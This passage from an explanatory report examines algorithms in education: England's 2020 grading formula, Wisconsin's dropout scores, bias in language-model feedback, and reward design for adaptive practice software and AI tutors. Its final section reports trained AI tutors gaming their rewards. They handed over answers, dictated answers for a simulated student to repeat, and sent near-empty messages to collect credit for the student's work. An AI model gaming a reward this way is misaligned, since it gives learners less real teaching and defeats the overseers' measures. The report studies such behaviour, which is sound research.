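Poor accuracy does not fully explain the anger. Ofqual's head of research told the Education Committee that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each had an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss the A in the exam. The model was designed to give a similar number a lower grade, but each of them could reasonably think of herself as an A pupil, and she had never sat the exam. Taylor concluded that pupils had lacked agency. An exam is also an imperfect proxy for what a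 pupil knows, but it gives her a chance to show that a prediction about her is wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the formula was unfair to poorer pupils. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that attainment gaps did not widen. Noden and colleagues found no link between pupils' socio-economic background and a large total drop from their teachers' grades, after controlling for school and subject. But the formula worked school by school, so controlling for school removes one of the main ways poorer pupils could have lost out. According to figures that Halfon put to Ofqual, the drop from teachers' grades at grade C and above was 10.42 points for poorer pupils and 8.34 for better-off ones. Ofqual replied that the final grades mattered more, and that changes between groups were no larger than in earlier years. That is good evidence that the formula added little new inequality, but the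 formula still carried forward any inequality already in schools' past results, some of which may have come from worse teaching.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used similar information for a different purpose. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil that estimated her chance of graduating from high school on time. The score was based on more than 40 facts about the pupil and her school, including test scores, family income and race. School counsellors used the scores mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

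In *False Alarm*, an investigation published in April 2023, the news organisation The Markup concluded that the system didn't work and might be giving teachers a worse view of pupils of colour. It reported that false alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) judged the system's accuracy more favourably in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on about 215,000 pupils.

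| Risk label | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low | Nearly 97 per cent |
| Moderate | 83 per cent |
| High | Under 70 per cent |

These figures help reconcile the two verdicts. The labels did sort pupils by risk. But most pupils labeled high-risk graduated on time, so a teacher who took the label to mean "this child will drop out" would usually have been wrong.

The label could help pupils only if it led someone to act. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether it helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who were nearly identical except for the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could have been zero. The method also measures the effect only near the cut-off, not for the pupils at highest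 risk. Nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received because of their scores, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, so even if the label did work, the state would not know which kind of help to repeat.

The evidence that early warning systems can help in the short run is somewhat better. In a trial with 73 schools in three other Midwestern states, one such system reduced chronic absence and course failure, according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023). Perdomo and colleagues describe the fall in absence as small and note that the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages.

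The scores may also have led schools to distribute help unfairly. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A lower score meant higher predicted risk, so a school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to need help. Both scores were low enough for a high-risk label, so for these pupils the order mattered only if a school couldn't help everyone with that label. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the difference had widened gaps in graduation.

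Some pupils felt that using race at all was disrespectful. One, writing in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), was taken aback that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures, and thought the state should use the information to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. The department said the system looked at the past to change what happened next, PBS Wisconsin reported. But a label can change how a child sees herself. *Metrics in education* (2018), a journal editorial, describes a seven-year-old in England who said "I'll be a nothing" as she prepared for a national test. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a long history of stigmatising "the dropout". This seems too sweeping if a score leads to help that a pupil wants, but Wisconsin had little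 evidence that its scores did.

Perdomo and colleagues found considerable support for the pupil's suggestion. They built one model that used everything known about each pupil and another that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and local income. They then used each model to identify the 11 per cent of pupils most at risk. Of the pupils identified by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those identified by the school and district model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that help which raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group. Just five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and help for a whole school could include smaller classes, which can't be given to pupils one by one on the basis of their scores.

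This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Of every 100 pupils selected, the full model identified about 39 who would not graduate on time and the school model about 32. If a programme helps only pupils who would otherwise drop out, the individual scores would target it better. The school model also misses struggling pupils in successful districts, though their schools may have more staff time for them.

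School-level information was a problem in England and a possible improvement in Wisconsin because the decisions were different. A grade is supposed to represent what one pupil can do, and her school's past record is poor evidence of that. Extra money or staff can go to a whole school without implying anything about any particular child in it.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Many people would want a risk score to meet two conditions. A high-risk label should mean the same thing for every group, so that the same share of labelled pupils in each group go on to drop out. The system should also miss the same share of future dropouts in each group and wrongly flag the same share of future graduates. A score generally can't meet both conditions when dropout rates differ between groups.

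Suppose two groups each have 1,000 pupils. Without help, 400 pupils in group A and 100 in group B will drop out. The system finds three-quarters of the future dropouts in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts found | 300 of 400 | 75 of 100 |
| **If the label means the same** | | |
| Graduates wrongly labelled | 200 of 600 (33%) | 50 of 900 (6%) |
| Labelled pupils who drop out | 300 of 500 (60%) | 75 of 125 (60%) |
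| **If the false alarm rates are equal** | | |
| Graduates wrongly labelled | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Labelled pupils who drop out | 300 of 360 (83%) | 75 of 165 (45%) |

The general rule follows from counting. If a share b of a group will drop out, and the system correctly labels a share t of those pupils and wrongly labels a share f of the rest, then the share of labelled pupils who drop out is

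bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

When t and f are fixed, this share rises with b. It can be the same in two groups with different dropout rates only if the system makes no false alarms or finds no dropouts. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, described this conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

This helps to explain how both criticisms of Wisconsin's system could be right. In 2019–20, 94 per cent of White pupils graduated on time but only 75 per cent of Black pupils did. With a gap that large, the system can label a larger share of Black than White pupils who would graduate as high-risk, even while it ranks a White pupil as higher risk than an equally at-risk Black pupil. The same score meant a different risk for each group, and Perdomo and colleagues think the state should have corrected that. But the correction would not have equalised false alarms, and could have increased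 them for non-White pupils by moving more of them up the risk ranking.

Which condition matters more depends on the label's consequences. If a labeled pupil gets a tutor, a false alarm mostly wastes some of the tutor's time, and the worse injustice is to miss a pupil who needed one. If the label leads teachers to expect less of a pupil, or keeps the pupil out of a demanding course, a false alarm harms the pupil and unequal rates are much harder to defend. A school therefore has to know how its staff use a score before it can judge whether the score is fair.

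### AI feedback and a pupil's background

Language models can respond differently to the same work when given information about the writer. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They changed only how the writer was described, using traits such as race, gender, motivation or learning needs. When the description mentioned race, language background or a disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantial criticism.

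A pupil who hears only that her essay is "powerful" doesn't find out that its second paragraph has no evidence. She gets less teaching than a classmate with the same essay who is told about the problem, even though the kinder comment may not look like discrimination. A school that compared only average marks, or asked pupils whether the feedback was encouraging, could miss the difference.

*LLMs Are Biased Teachers* (2025), by Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, tested how nine models wrote and chose explanations for pupils of different backgrounds. The differences were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race, and some went against the usual stereotypes. Not every difference is unjust, since a pupil with a reading disability may need a simpler explanation. But family income doesn't show how difficult an explanation a pupil can follow.

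A school can remove names and background details before it uses such a tool, but it can't remove dialect from a pupil's writing so easily. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found that language models associated speakers of German dialects with more negative traits than speakers of standard German, and that this bias affected the models' decisions about them. The study did not test school marking, so it doesn't show that marking tools have this bias, but it is a reason to check them for it. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better or worse. A school can run a simple check on its own tool by submitting the same essays several times with different names or descriptions, then comparing both the marks and the comments.

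### Would human judgement be fairer?

As defenders of published scores argue, numbers can also expose injustice. Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States, at around 90 per cent, but the rate for Black pupils is 19 points lower than for White pupils. That gap is visible only because the state counts graduates by race. No Child Left Behind made American states publish test results by group to expose such gaps.

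Teachers' judgements have biases of their own. Research reviewed in Ofqual's report suggests that about half of teachers' predicted grades are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Differences between teacher assessments and exam results are sometimes linked to ethnicity, gender or special educational needs, though these effects tend to be small and vary by subject. Teachers seem better at ranking their pupils than at predicting grades, which is why Ofqual relied on their rankings. But the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to Education Select Committee* (2020) warned that the rankings were highly uncertain, particularly for pupils in the middle of the ranking.

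When England cancelled exams again in 2021, ministers promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms. Schools Week's *A-levels, inflation and plan B* reported that the attainment gaps for Black and poorer pupils widened that year. This suggests that removing the algorithm was not enough to make grades fair, though it doesn't prove that teachers were biased, because the pandemic had also disrupted some children's education more than others'. Teachers can at least hear a pupil's reasons and change their minds, but schools have to give them the time and authority to do so.

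## What do adaptive practice systems learn to reward?

Adaptive practice software affects a pupil every few minutes, whereas Ofqual's formula and Wisconsin's dropout scores affected each pupil once or a few times. The software chooses her next question and the help she gets when she answers wrongly. Each choice matters little, but a popular system makes millions of them, and they all depend on what its engineers decided to reward.

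CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free online courses, runs an unusually well-documented adaptive practice system. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learned which help to give students in six middle and high school science courses.

### Estimating ability and choosing a question

The software first has to work out how much a pupil knows. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a pupil of ability z answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

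P = 1 / (1 + e^−(z − d)).

A pupil has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that matches her ability, 73 per cent for one a unit easier, and 27 per cent for one a unit harder. After each answer the software revises its estimate of z, and a surprising answer changes the estimate more than an expected one. CK-12's version also allows for lucky guesses and for differences in how well questions separate strong from weak pupils.

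The software then looks for a question close to the pupil's estimated ability. If she gets it wrong, she sees one piece of help and tries again, but only her first answer counts towards the ability estimate. She completes the session when she reaches ten correct answers.

### Learning which help to show

CK-12's experts had written several kinds of help for most questions. A pupil might see a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or the first letter of the answer. Experts find it hard to predict which of these will work best, so the system treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to try each slot machine in a row to learn what it pays, but loses money on the poor ones. A bandit algorithm tries the options, records the reward that follows each, and comes to favour the one with the highest average reward.

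Between August 2022 and May 2023, CK-12's software chose help at random nearly 24 million times for about a million students. It then compared the average rewards for about 43,000 pieces of help on about 10,000 questions, and kept the one with the highest average for each question.

Everyone who gets a given question wrong sees the same help, so the result is less personal than the word "adaptive" suggests. Schmucker and colleagues also tested whether the software should vary the help according to details such as a pupil's estimated ability or response times. Doing so significantly improved success on the second attempt for three of nearly 7,500 pieces of help, and estimated ability for one.

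### Seven measures for two goals

The designers wanted pupils to gain knowledge and to stay engaged, but software cannot observe either of these directly. The researchers and subject experts therefore listed seven things that they could calculate from the logs:

- whether the pupil's second attempt was right
- her estimated ability at the end of the session
- whether she reached ten correct answers
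- the share of later questions she got right first time
- whether she got the next question right first time
- how long she took over later questions
- how confident she said she felt at the end

They built the reward from the first two:

R = 0.4 × second-attempt success + 0.6 × estimated ability.

Second-attempt success is scored 1 or 0. The designers assumed that solving the current question would keep a pupil engaged, and that a higher ability estimate would show that the help had taught her something she could use elsewhere. Apart from second-attempt success, the reward includes nothing meant to capture engagement. The designers left out confidence, the only measure based on pupils' own reports of how they felt.

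To choose the weights, they compared different mixtures on 178 biology questions where the kind of help seemed to affect ability.

| How the software chose help | Right on second attempt | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| To raise second-attempt success only | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| To raise estimated ability only | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| To raise the 0.4/0.6 mixture | 63.7% | 0.332 |

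The best help for the current question was therefore not always the best for later ones. The mixture did as well on ability as training on ability alone, and it lost only part of the gain on second attempts. The ability estimates have wide margins of error, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

One question about proteins in cell membranes shows how the trade-off can arise. After reading a paragraph on how different proteins attach to the membrane, 77 per cent of pupils got the question right on their second attempt. Among pupils given a hint that "mono-" means single or alone, 69 per cent got it right, but they ended the session with higher estimated ability (0.20 against 0.09). Perhaps they had to think harder, although a difference of this size could also be chance. Two other pieces of help, including the definitions, produced worse results than no help.

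### Why noise favours the narrower measure

Estimated ability depends on everything a pupil does in a session, so a single hint is only one of many influences on it. In the biology course, the variance of estimated ability was about 16 times that of second-attempt success (3.621 against 0.221), but the average gap between the best and worst help options was only slightly larger (0.302 against 0.230). A statistical test could therefore distinguish the options by second-attempt success for 70.5 per cent of questions across the six courses, but by ability for only 11.0 per cent.

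If the software always kept the option with the highest combined reward, it would often keep one that had scored well by chance, so Schmucker and colleagues added a rule. For each question, the software finds the option with the best combined reward and the option with the best second-attempt success. It keeps the first only if its combined reward is higher than the second's by a statistically significant margin. Otherwise it keeps the second.

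Suppose 500 pupils see a hint and another 500 see a paragraph, with these invented results:

| Help (invented figures) | Right on second attempt | Estimated ability | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Paragraph | 70% | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The hint does better on the reward that the designers chose. But if the standard deviation of pupils' rewards is 1.2, close to the level in CK-12's data, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/500), or about 0.076. The difference is too uncertain for the software to act on, so every pupil gets the paragraph. The software would need about 2,800 pupils per option for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the hint's advantage at the 5 per cent level. The ten-point difference in second attempts has a standard error of only three points, so 500 pupils per option are enough to detect it.

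The real question about membrane proteins would have the same result. The hint had a higher combined reward than the paragraph (0.394 against 0.363), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This rule has a good defence. When the researchers checked their choices on separate data, training on second-attempt success was, for the average question, also the most effective way to raise ability and session completion. The measures are only weakly related, but a reliable measure can still be more useful for training than a more relevant one that is very noisy. Across all 1,336 biology questions in the analysis, training for second-attempt success led to almost the same estimated ability as training for the combined reward (0.101 and 0.104, compared with 0.058 for random help). The fallback therefore seems to lose little that is measurable in CK-12's logs.

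But the same reasoning counts against any outcome that takes longer to appear. The ability estimate covers only one session. Whether a pupil still understands cell membranes in June depends on months of other lessons, so the effect of one hint would be harder still to detect. Even if a designer included that outcome in the reward, a rule like CK-12's would still choose most of the help based on what happens in the next minute.

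### What the reward achieved

In 2023 CK-12 tested the trained system in more than 166,000 live practice sessions, randomly assigning each to the learned choices or to random help. The learned choices raised second-attempt success by 4.0 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the course. The share of sessions in which pupils reached ten correct answers rose by 1.1 to 4.3 points, though the smallest gain, in physics, could be due to chance. Estimated ability rose by roughly 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations.

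These are useful gains from a change that requires no extra work from pupils or teachers. But random help is easy to beat, since it includes the hints that do harm. In a tougher comparison, using past data, the system's learned choices led to 67.3 per cent of second attempts being right, against 61.5 per cent when pupils were always shown a paragraph. Neither comparison used a test outside the software, and most of the questions tested simple recall, so the gains may not extend to a biology exam or to deeper questions.

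The system's choice of help also suggests that second-attempt success is a doubtful measure of learning. For about a third of short-answer biology questions, the system settled on giving the first letter of the answer. A first letter can help a pupil recall a word she half knows, which may be good practice, but it can also let her guess. A correct second attempt scores 1 either way. Her later answers might show whether she recalled the word or guessed it, but they affect only the noisier half of the reward.

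### Harder questions, finished tasks and longer use

Newer designs reward other things, and each misses something. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) set the reward at zero for a wrong answer. For a right answer, the reward is the difference in difficulty between that question and the easiest one available. This avoids favouring easy questions, as rewarding correct answers alone would do. The software now searches for the hardest question that a pupil can probably still solve.

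However, "probably" means a different chance of success for different pupils. Under the Rasch model, the expected reward is highest when the chance of failure equals 1/(d − d_min), where d is the difficulty of the chosen question and d_min is that of the easiest. If d_min is −2 and questions are chosen to maximise this reward, a strong pupil of ability 2 answers 69 per cent of her questions correctly, while a weak pupil of ability −1 answers only 36 per cent correctly. Adding much easier questions to the bank would reduce the weak pupil's failures, but she would still fail more often than her stronger classmate.

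Girard and colleagues describe their reward as a proxy for a good balance of challenge and success rather than a direct measure of long-term learning. Their model also treats each pupil's ability as fixed, so it cannot represent pupils who improve through practice or become discouraged after several failures.

Rewarding pupils for finishing tasks has a different problem, because they can finish with too much help. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) trained software to decide when students could use an AI chatbot during a reading exercise. The software's reward favoured completing the task and penalised taking a long time. Those terms alone would probably have encouraged early access, so the researchers added a bonus for access after a student had struggled, a penalty for access too soon, and a bonus for alternating between tasks with and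 without AI.

The software was trained on simulated students and then tested with 105 real ones at university. On a later test without AI, marked out of 8, students with timed access averaged 5.11, those with unlimited access 4.03, and those with no access 5.25. Timing the access avoided most of the harm from the chatbot but gave no advantage over doing without it. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 105 would normally provide, because there were only nine sessions and everyone in a session had the same kind of access, so some of the difference may have come from the sessions themselves. The reward does not include how well students do later without AI, or what they remember a week afterwards.

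In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a vocabulary app's reward around forgetting. The reward gives credit for the chance that the learner had forgotten a word before she studied it, and for any increase in the memory's half-life, the time it takes for her chance of recalling the word to fall to 50 per cent. If a word's half-life is four days and she last saw it four days ago, studying it again earns 0.5 plus the credit for a longer half-life. CK-12's reward gives no such credit for revision.

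The software also multiplies future rewards by the estimated chance that the learner will carry on. This is realistic, since people can't learn from an app they have abandoned, but it makes the total reward depend heavily on keeping them there. If each step earns 1, the expected total is 5 when the learner always has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, and 10 when the chance is 90 per cent. A course that taught half as much per step would therefore score equally well if it raised the chance of continuing from 80 to 90 per cent. The software counts every departure as a loss, even when a learner stops because she has learned enough. The memory estimates are also uncertain, because learners themselves report whether they remember a word, and the model assumes they know it perfectly just after studying it. The reported improvements come from simulated learners, and the reward does not measure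 whether a real learner can use the word in a sentence.

### Pupils who game the software

Pupils may also try to raise the number on the screen. Researchers call it "gaming the system" when a pupil exploits the software's features to get through the work instead of thinking about the content. She might click through the hints until one reveals the answer, or try each option in turn.

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, cite many studies that link gaming with lower grades and less learning. In one of those studies, features of the software, such as abstract hints and poor toolbars, explained up to 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as pupils' traits, such as interest in maths. Zhang and colleagues also recorded ten university students thinking aloud as they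 solved chemistry problems. The students often talked more while gaming, and were more likely to notice mistakes, but they planned less. Their comments suggest that some gaming involves real effort, although ten paid volunteers sitting with a researcher are weak evidence about how bored 13-year-olds behave in class.

Hints can make the problem worse. The review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that next-step hints help more pupils complete their work, but can also encourage them to request hints rapidly without engaging with the exercise, and often fail to teach why the step is right. A company that counted completed exercises would see an improvement even if pupils didn't understand the steps.

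Gaming also distorts the software's estimate of what a pupil knows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, altered records from two maths programs to imitate different kinds of gaming, then used them to train models that predict pupils' answers. Imitating random guessing reduced a standard measure of the models' accuracy by 15.2 per cent on average, while imitating hint abuse reduced it by only 1.8 per cent. Hint abuse can still cause problems, because a pupil who copies answers from hints can appear to have mastered a skill, and the software may then give her work that is too hard. A company that monitored only the accuracy of its predictions might hardly notice the problem.

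CK-12's ability estimate is partly protected because it ignores second attempts. But a pupil could type anything to get the help and then use it to find the answer, and the system would credit the help for her success. Schmucker and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether pupils had engaged meaningfully with the help.

### Minutes as a target

Schools often judge practice software by a simpler number, the minutes pupils spend on it. In *Responsible Use of Technology in the Classroom*, Curriculum Associates recommends 30 to 49 minutes per subject per week on its widely used program i-Ready. One school district's page for families, *Personalized Instruction*, asks pupils in grades 6 to 12 to spend 80 minutes a week on the program.

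Products measure usage time differently. Imagine Learning's *How usage time is calculated in Imagine Math PreK-2* explains that the timer runs while a pupil works on an exercise and stops when she leaves or has been idle for 10 minutes. A pupil who daydreams for nine minutes and then answers the question could apparently receive credit for all nine. DreamBox, another maths program, also reports "quality lessons". DreamBox Learning's *The Student Usage Report (Educators)* explains that these exclude any lesson a pupil finishes in under five minutes without clear signs of effort. This should filter out rushed lessons, but the measure probably still counts lessons in which a pupil daydreams.

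Many pupils use practice systems far less than recommended. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran trials of an AI reading tutor involving 355 elementary pupils in two American school districts. The provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week. Among pupils who were supposed to use the tutor on their own, 61 per cent in one district and 53 per cent in the other ever did so, and average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week. The pupils who most needed practice got the least, since those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education.

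Other pupils in the trials worked with a human tutor, who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The tutoring added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. Pupils also read 71 to 80 per cent more stories, but their reading scores did not improve. The researchers treated the number of stories read as a separate measure of engagement. It is probably a better measure than minutes, since it requires some progress through the material, but a pupil can finish a story without enjoying or understanding it.

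Low use may not harm pupils. Carly Robinson, who led the trials, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the researchers didn't know why pupils stayed away, and that whatever the pupils did instead may have been good for them. But low use should affect how a school reads a company's claims. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* reported in 2024 that only 4.7 per cent of pupils in a study by Khan Academy, a provider of free online lessons, had used its program for the recommended 30 minutes a week. Good results for such a small group may be due more to the pupils in it than to the software.

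In September 2026, Susanna Loeb, who worked on the reading trials, said researchers' biggest finding about AI tutors was that take-up was very low. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* also quotes the head of Amira, which sells an AI reading tutor, as replying that many independent teams had found positive effects. Both could be right, because a program can help the pupils who use it even if most pupils don't use it.

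Time spent on a system can still be a reasonable proxy for learning when pupils spend that time practising. Brunskill, Oreopoulos and colleagues studied more than 200,000 pupils in districts that used Khan Academy (described in Stanford University, 2026). They compared classes within the same school, and classes taught by the same teacher, as practice time changed. The gain in maths scores was small, at 0.031 standard deviations, but it went with only about 11 minutes of practice a week, and gains grew roughly in line with practice time.

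A field experiment in India produced a much larger gain. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, report that weekly use of Khan Academy rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes and maths achievement by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The programme set a target, but its staff also protected time for practice, supervised pupils in class, monitored their progress and coordinated the exercises with their teachers. A school that copied only the 47 minutes of practice would lack this support, which may have been responsible for much of the gain.

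## What do AI tutors learn when rewarded for a pupil's success?

CK-12's software could only choose among hints that experts had written. An AI tutor writes its own messages, so training can change everything about them, including whether they give the pupil the answer. Answer handover, which some papers call leakage, means giving a pupil the solution, either outright or by leaving her only a trivial step.

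Language models readily give answers unless trained or instructed not to. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) give two reasons for this in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The text that models learn from contains many questions followed directly by answers, and later training on people's ratings favours replies that help immediately, giving no credit for a question that helps three turns later. But a tutor that withholds too much help leaves the pupil stuck. The learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Several research groups have tried to train models to handle it by rewarding them for a pupil's success.

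### A reward for solving the problem

This kind of training takes thousands of conversations, so a second language model usually plays the pupil. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor in this way, starting from an open model called Qwen2.5-7B. Their simulated student was another open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve about a quarter of the maths problems without help. Training went as follows:

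1. The tutor and the simulated student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns.
2. The student attempts the same problem eight times, with the conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate.
3. A third model, acting as judge, checks the conversation for answer handover and for poor style, such as very long messages. It makes each check twice, and a single rejection is enough to fail the conversation.
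4. After eight conversations about the same problem, the software adjusts the tutor so that replies like those in the higher-scoring conversations become more likely.

One run used about 2,000 problems, and therefore some 16,000 conversations, at an estimated cost of $400. Apart from small terms for format and length, the reward was

R = s − λ if the judge rejects the conversation, and R = s otherwise,

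where s is the solve rate and λ is a penalty that the developers choose.

Suppose that telling the student the answer always leads to a correct solution but is always rejected, while guiding her leads to a correct solution 60 per cent of the time and is always accepted. If λ is the penalty for rejection, telling scores 1 − λ and guiding scores 0.6 on average, so telling scores higher whenever λ is below 0.4. On a harder problem, where guiding succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, telling scores higher until λ reaches 0.8. A moderate penalty is therefore most likely to be too small on the problems where the student most needs teaching. Once λ is above 1, telling scores below zero, which is worse than guidance that never works, provided the judge detects every case of telling. If it misses half of them, telling scores 1 − λ/2 on average, and λ has to be above 2 to bring that below zero.

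The researchers trained tutors with several penalties and tested them on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled how often the tutor gave away the answer. Penalties reduced this, though not steadily, and some of the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. At λ = 1.25, giving away the answer should never have increased the tutor's reward, yet the tutor still did it in 15.1 per cent of conversations. One possible reason is that a different model judged the final test, and the two models may have classified handovers differently.

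Much of the 15-point gap in solve rate between the first and last trained tutors may not be a real loss, because a student who can see the conversation can copy the answer from it. However, the judge's approval isn't enough as a reward on its own. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward, handover fell to 3.4 per cent, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

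One of the paper's examples shows how little the judge's approval guaranteed. In the problem, someone means to press a calculator's x² key but presses √x by mistake and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 tells the student that the original number must be 9², asks for the value of 9², and then says the correct answer is 81. It adds, "we're not giving the answer away", and congratulates the student on working it out alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as a good example of guidance. Neither of the judge's two tasks included checking the maths, so only the solve rate could penalise the mistake.

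### A test on a new problem

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier tutor, changed how they measured success. They trained a family of tutors called EDUARDO, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. After each conversation, the student attempts a new problem that needs the same method. For example, if the tutor has helped it find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the new problem might be to find the same sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so the student can't solve the second problem by repeating the first answer.

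The software also replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)" before the test. The student sees only its own side of the conversation, much as a pupil might take her own notes into an exam but not her teacher's. The reward depends on the learning gain,

g = (after − before) / (1 − before),

where "before" and "after" are the shares of 16 attempts at the new problem that the student gets right. If it gets 4 right before the conversation and 7 right afterwards, the gain is (0.4375 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.25. Dividing by the room for improvement stops the reward from favouring easy problems.

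A conversation gets a reward of −0.2 if the tutor makes a mathematical error or gives away the solution, however well the student does on the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried a fixed penalty like this, but their student could still copy, so the solve rate rewarded giving away the solution while the penalty discouraged it. When the test uses a new problem and hides the messages, giving away the solution should no longer have an advantage.

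The researchers then removed one part of the design at a time, using their smallest tutor.

| Version of the smallest tutor | Learning gain | Answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13 per cent figure is unreliable because 27 per cent of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message cannot reveal the solution. The comparison between the first two rows is more important. Without the conditions, the tutor gave the solution twice as often, but the learning gain was almost the same.

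The student gained about 0.24 with either of these two tutors, so the gain could not be used to tell them apart. This is because training never alters the student model, and the model has no memory beyond the text in front of it. It does better on the test only when its own earlier messages contain something useful. If the tutor states the method and the student writes it back, the method remains in the student's messages after the tutor's words are hidden, and it is just as useful as a method the student worked out.

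Telling therefore no longer raised the reward, but it did not lower it either. Most language models start with a habit of telling, and according to the paper, training weakens a habit only if the habit lowers the reward. In the no-handover condition, telling did lower the reward.

A child who copies a method may do well on a similar problem two minutes later, as may a child who works it out. The child who copied would probably do worse the following week, since research that Macina and colleagues cite suggests that people retain what they produce themselves better than what they read. A simulated student that cannot forget would not show this difference.

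During development, the tutors also found two ways to cheat the test. Some told the student the answer and asked it to repeat the words, which put the answer into the student's notes. Others sent messages with almost no content while the student made progress alone, and were rewarded for its work. The final version of the correctness condition also rejects a tutor that dictates or never engages with the problem. The researchers watched for such behaviour partly by reading conversations, which was sensible because a rising reward would have looked like success.

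### Moves that training added and removed

The EDUARDO reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so any change in how the tutor teaches is evidence of what the reward favours. To measure the changes, Macina and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort tutors' messages into 13 kinds of teaching move. They compared their largest tutor with the model it was trained from, using the same plain prompt and 100 scenes based on real tutoring sessions.

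| Teaching move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor explained less and supplied fewer answers, which was the purpose of the no-handover condition. It also more than doubled how often it asked for reasons, although it could have turned to analogies, hints or smaller steps instead. This fits the test, because only the student's own writing carries over to it, and a student that has written out its reasons has more to reuse.

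In one scene, the student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between them, and the student explains that one adds two each time while the other multiplies. The untrained model gives that explanation itself and tells the student to click "Check". Many teachers would prefer the first conversation for reasons unrelated to the reward, so in this case training on the proxy also served the goal.

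The tutor had some help in discovering this, since its instructions during training included the advice that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. Prompting can also produce such behaviour. When commercial models were given a prompt that spelled out what good tutoring required, they scored between 0.79 and 0.92 for pushing students to reason rigorously, while EDUARDO scored 0.67. In the comparison with a plain prompt, EDUARDO was close to the best of them.

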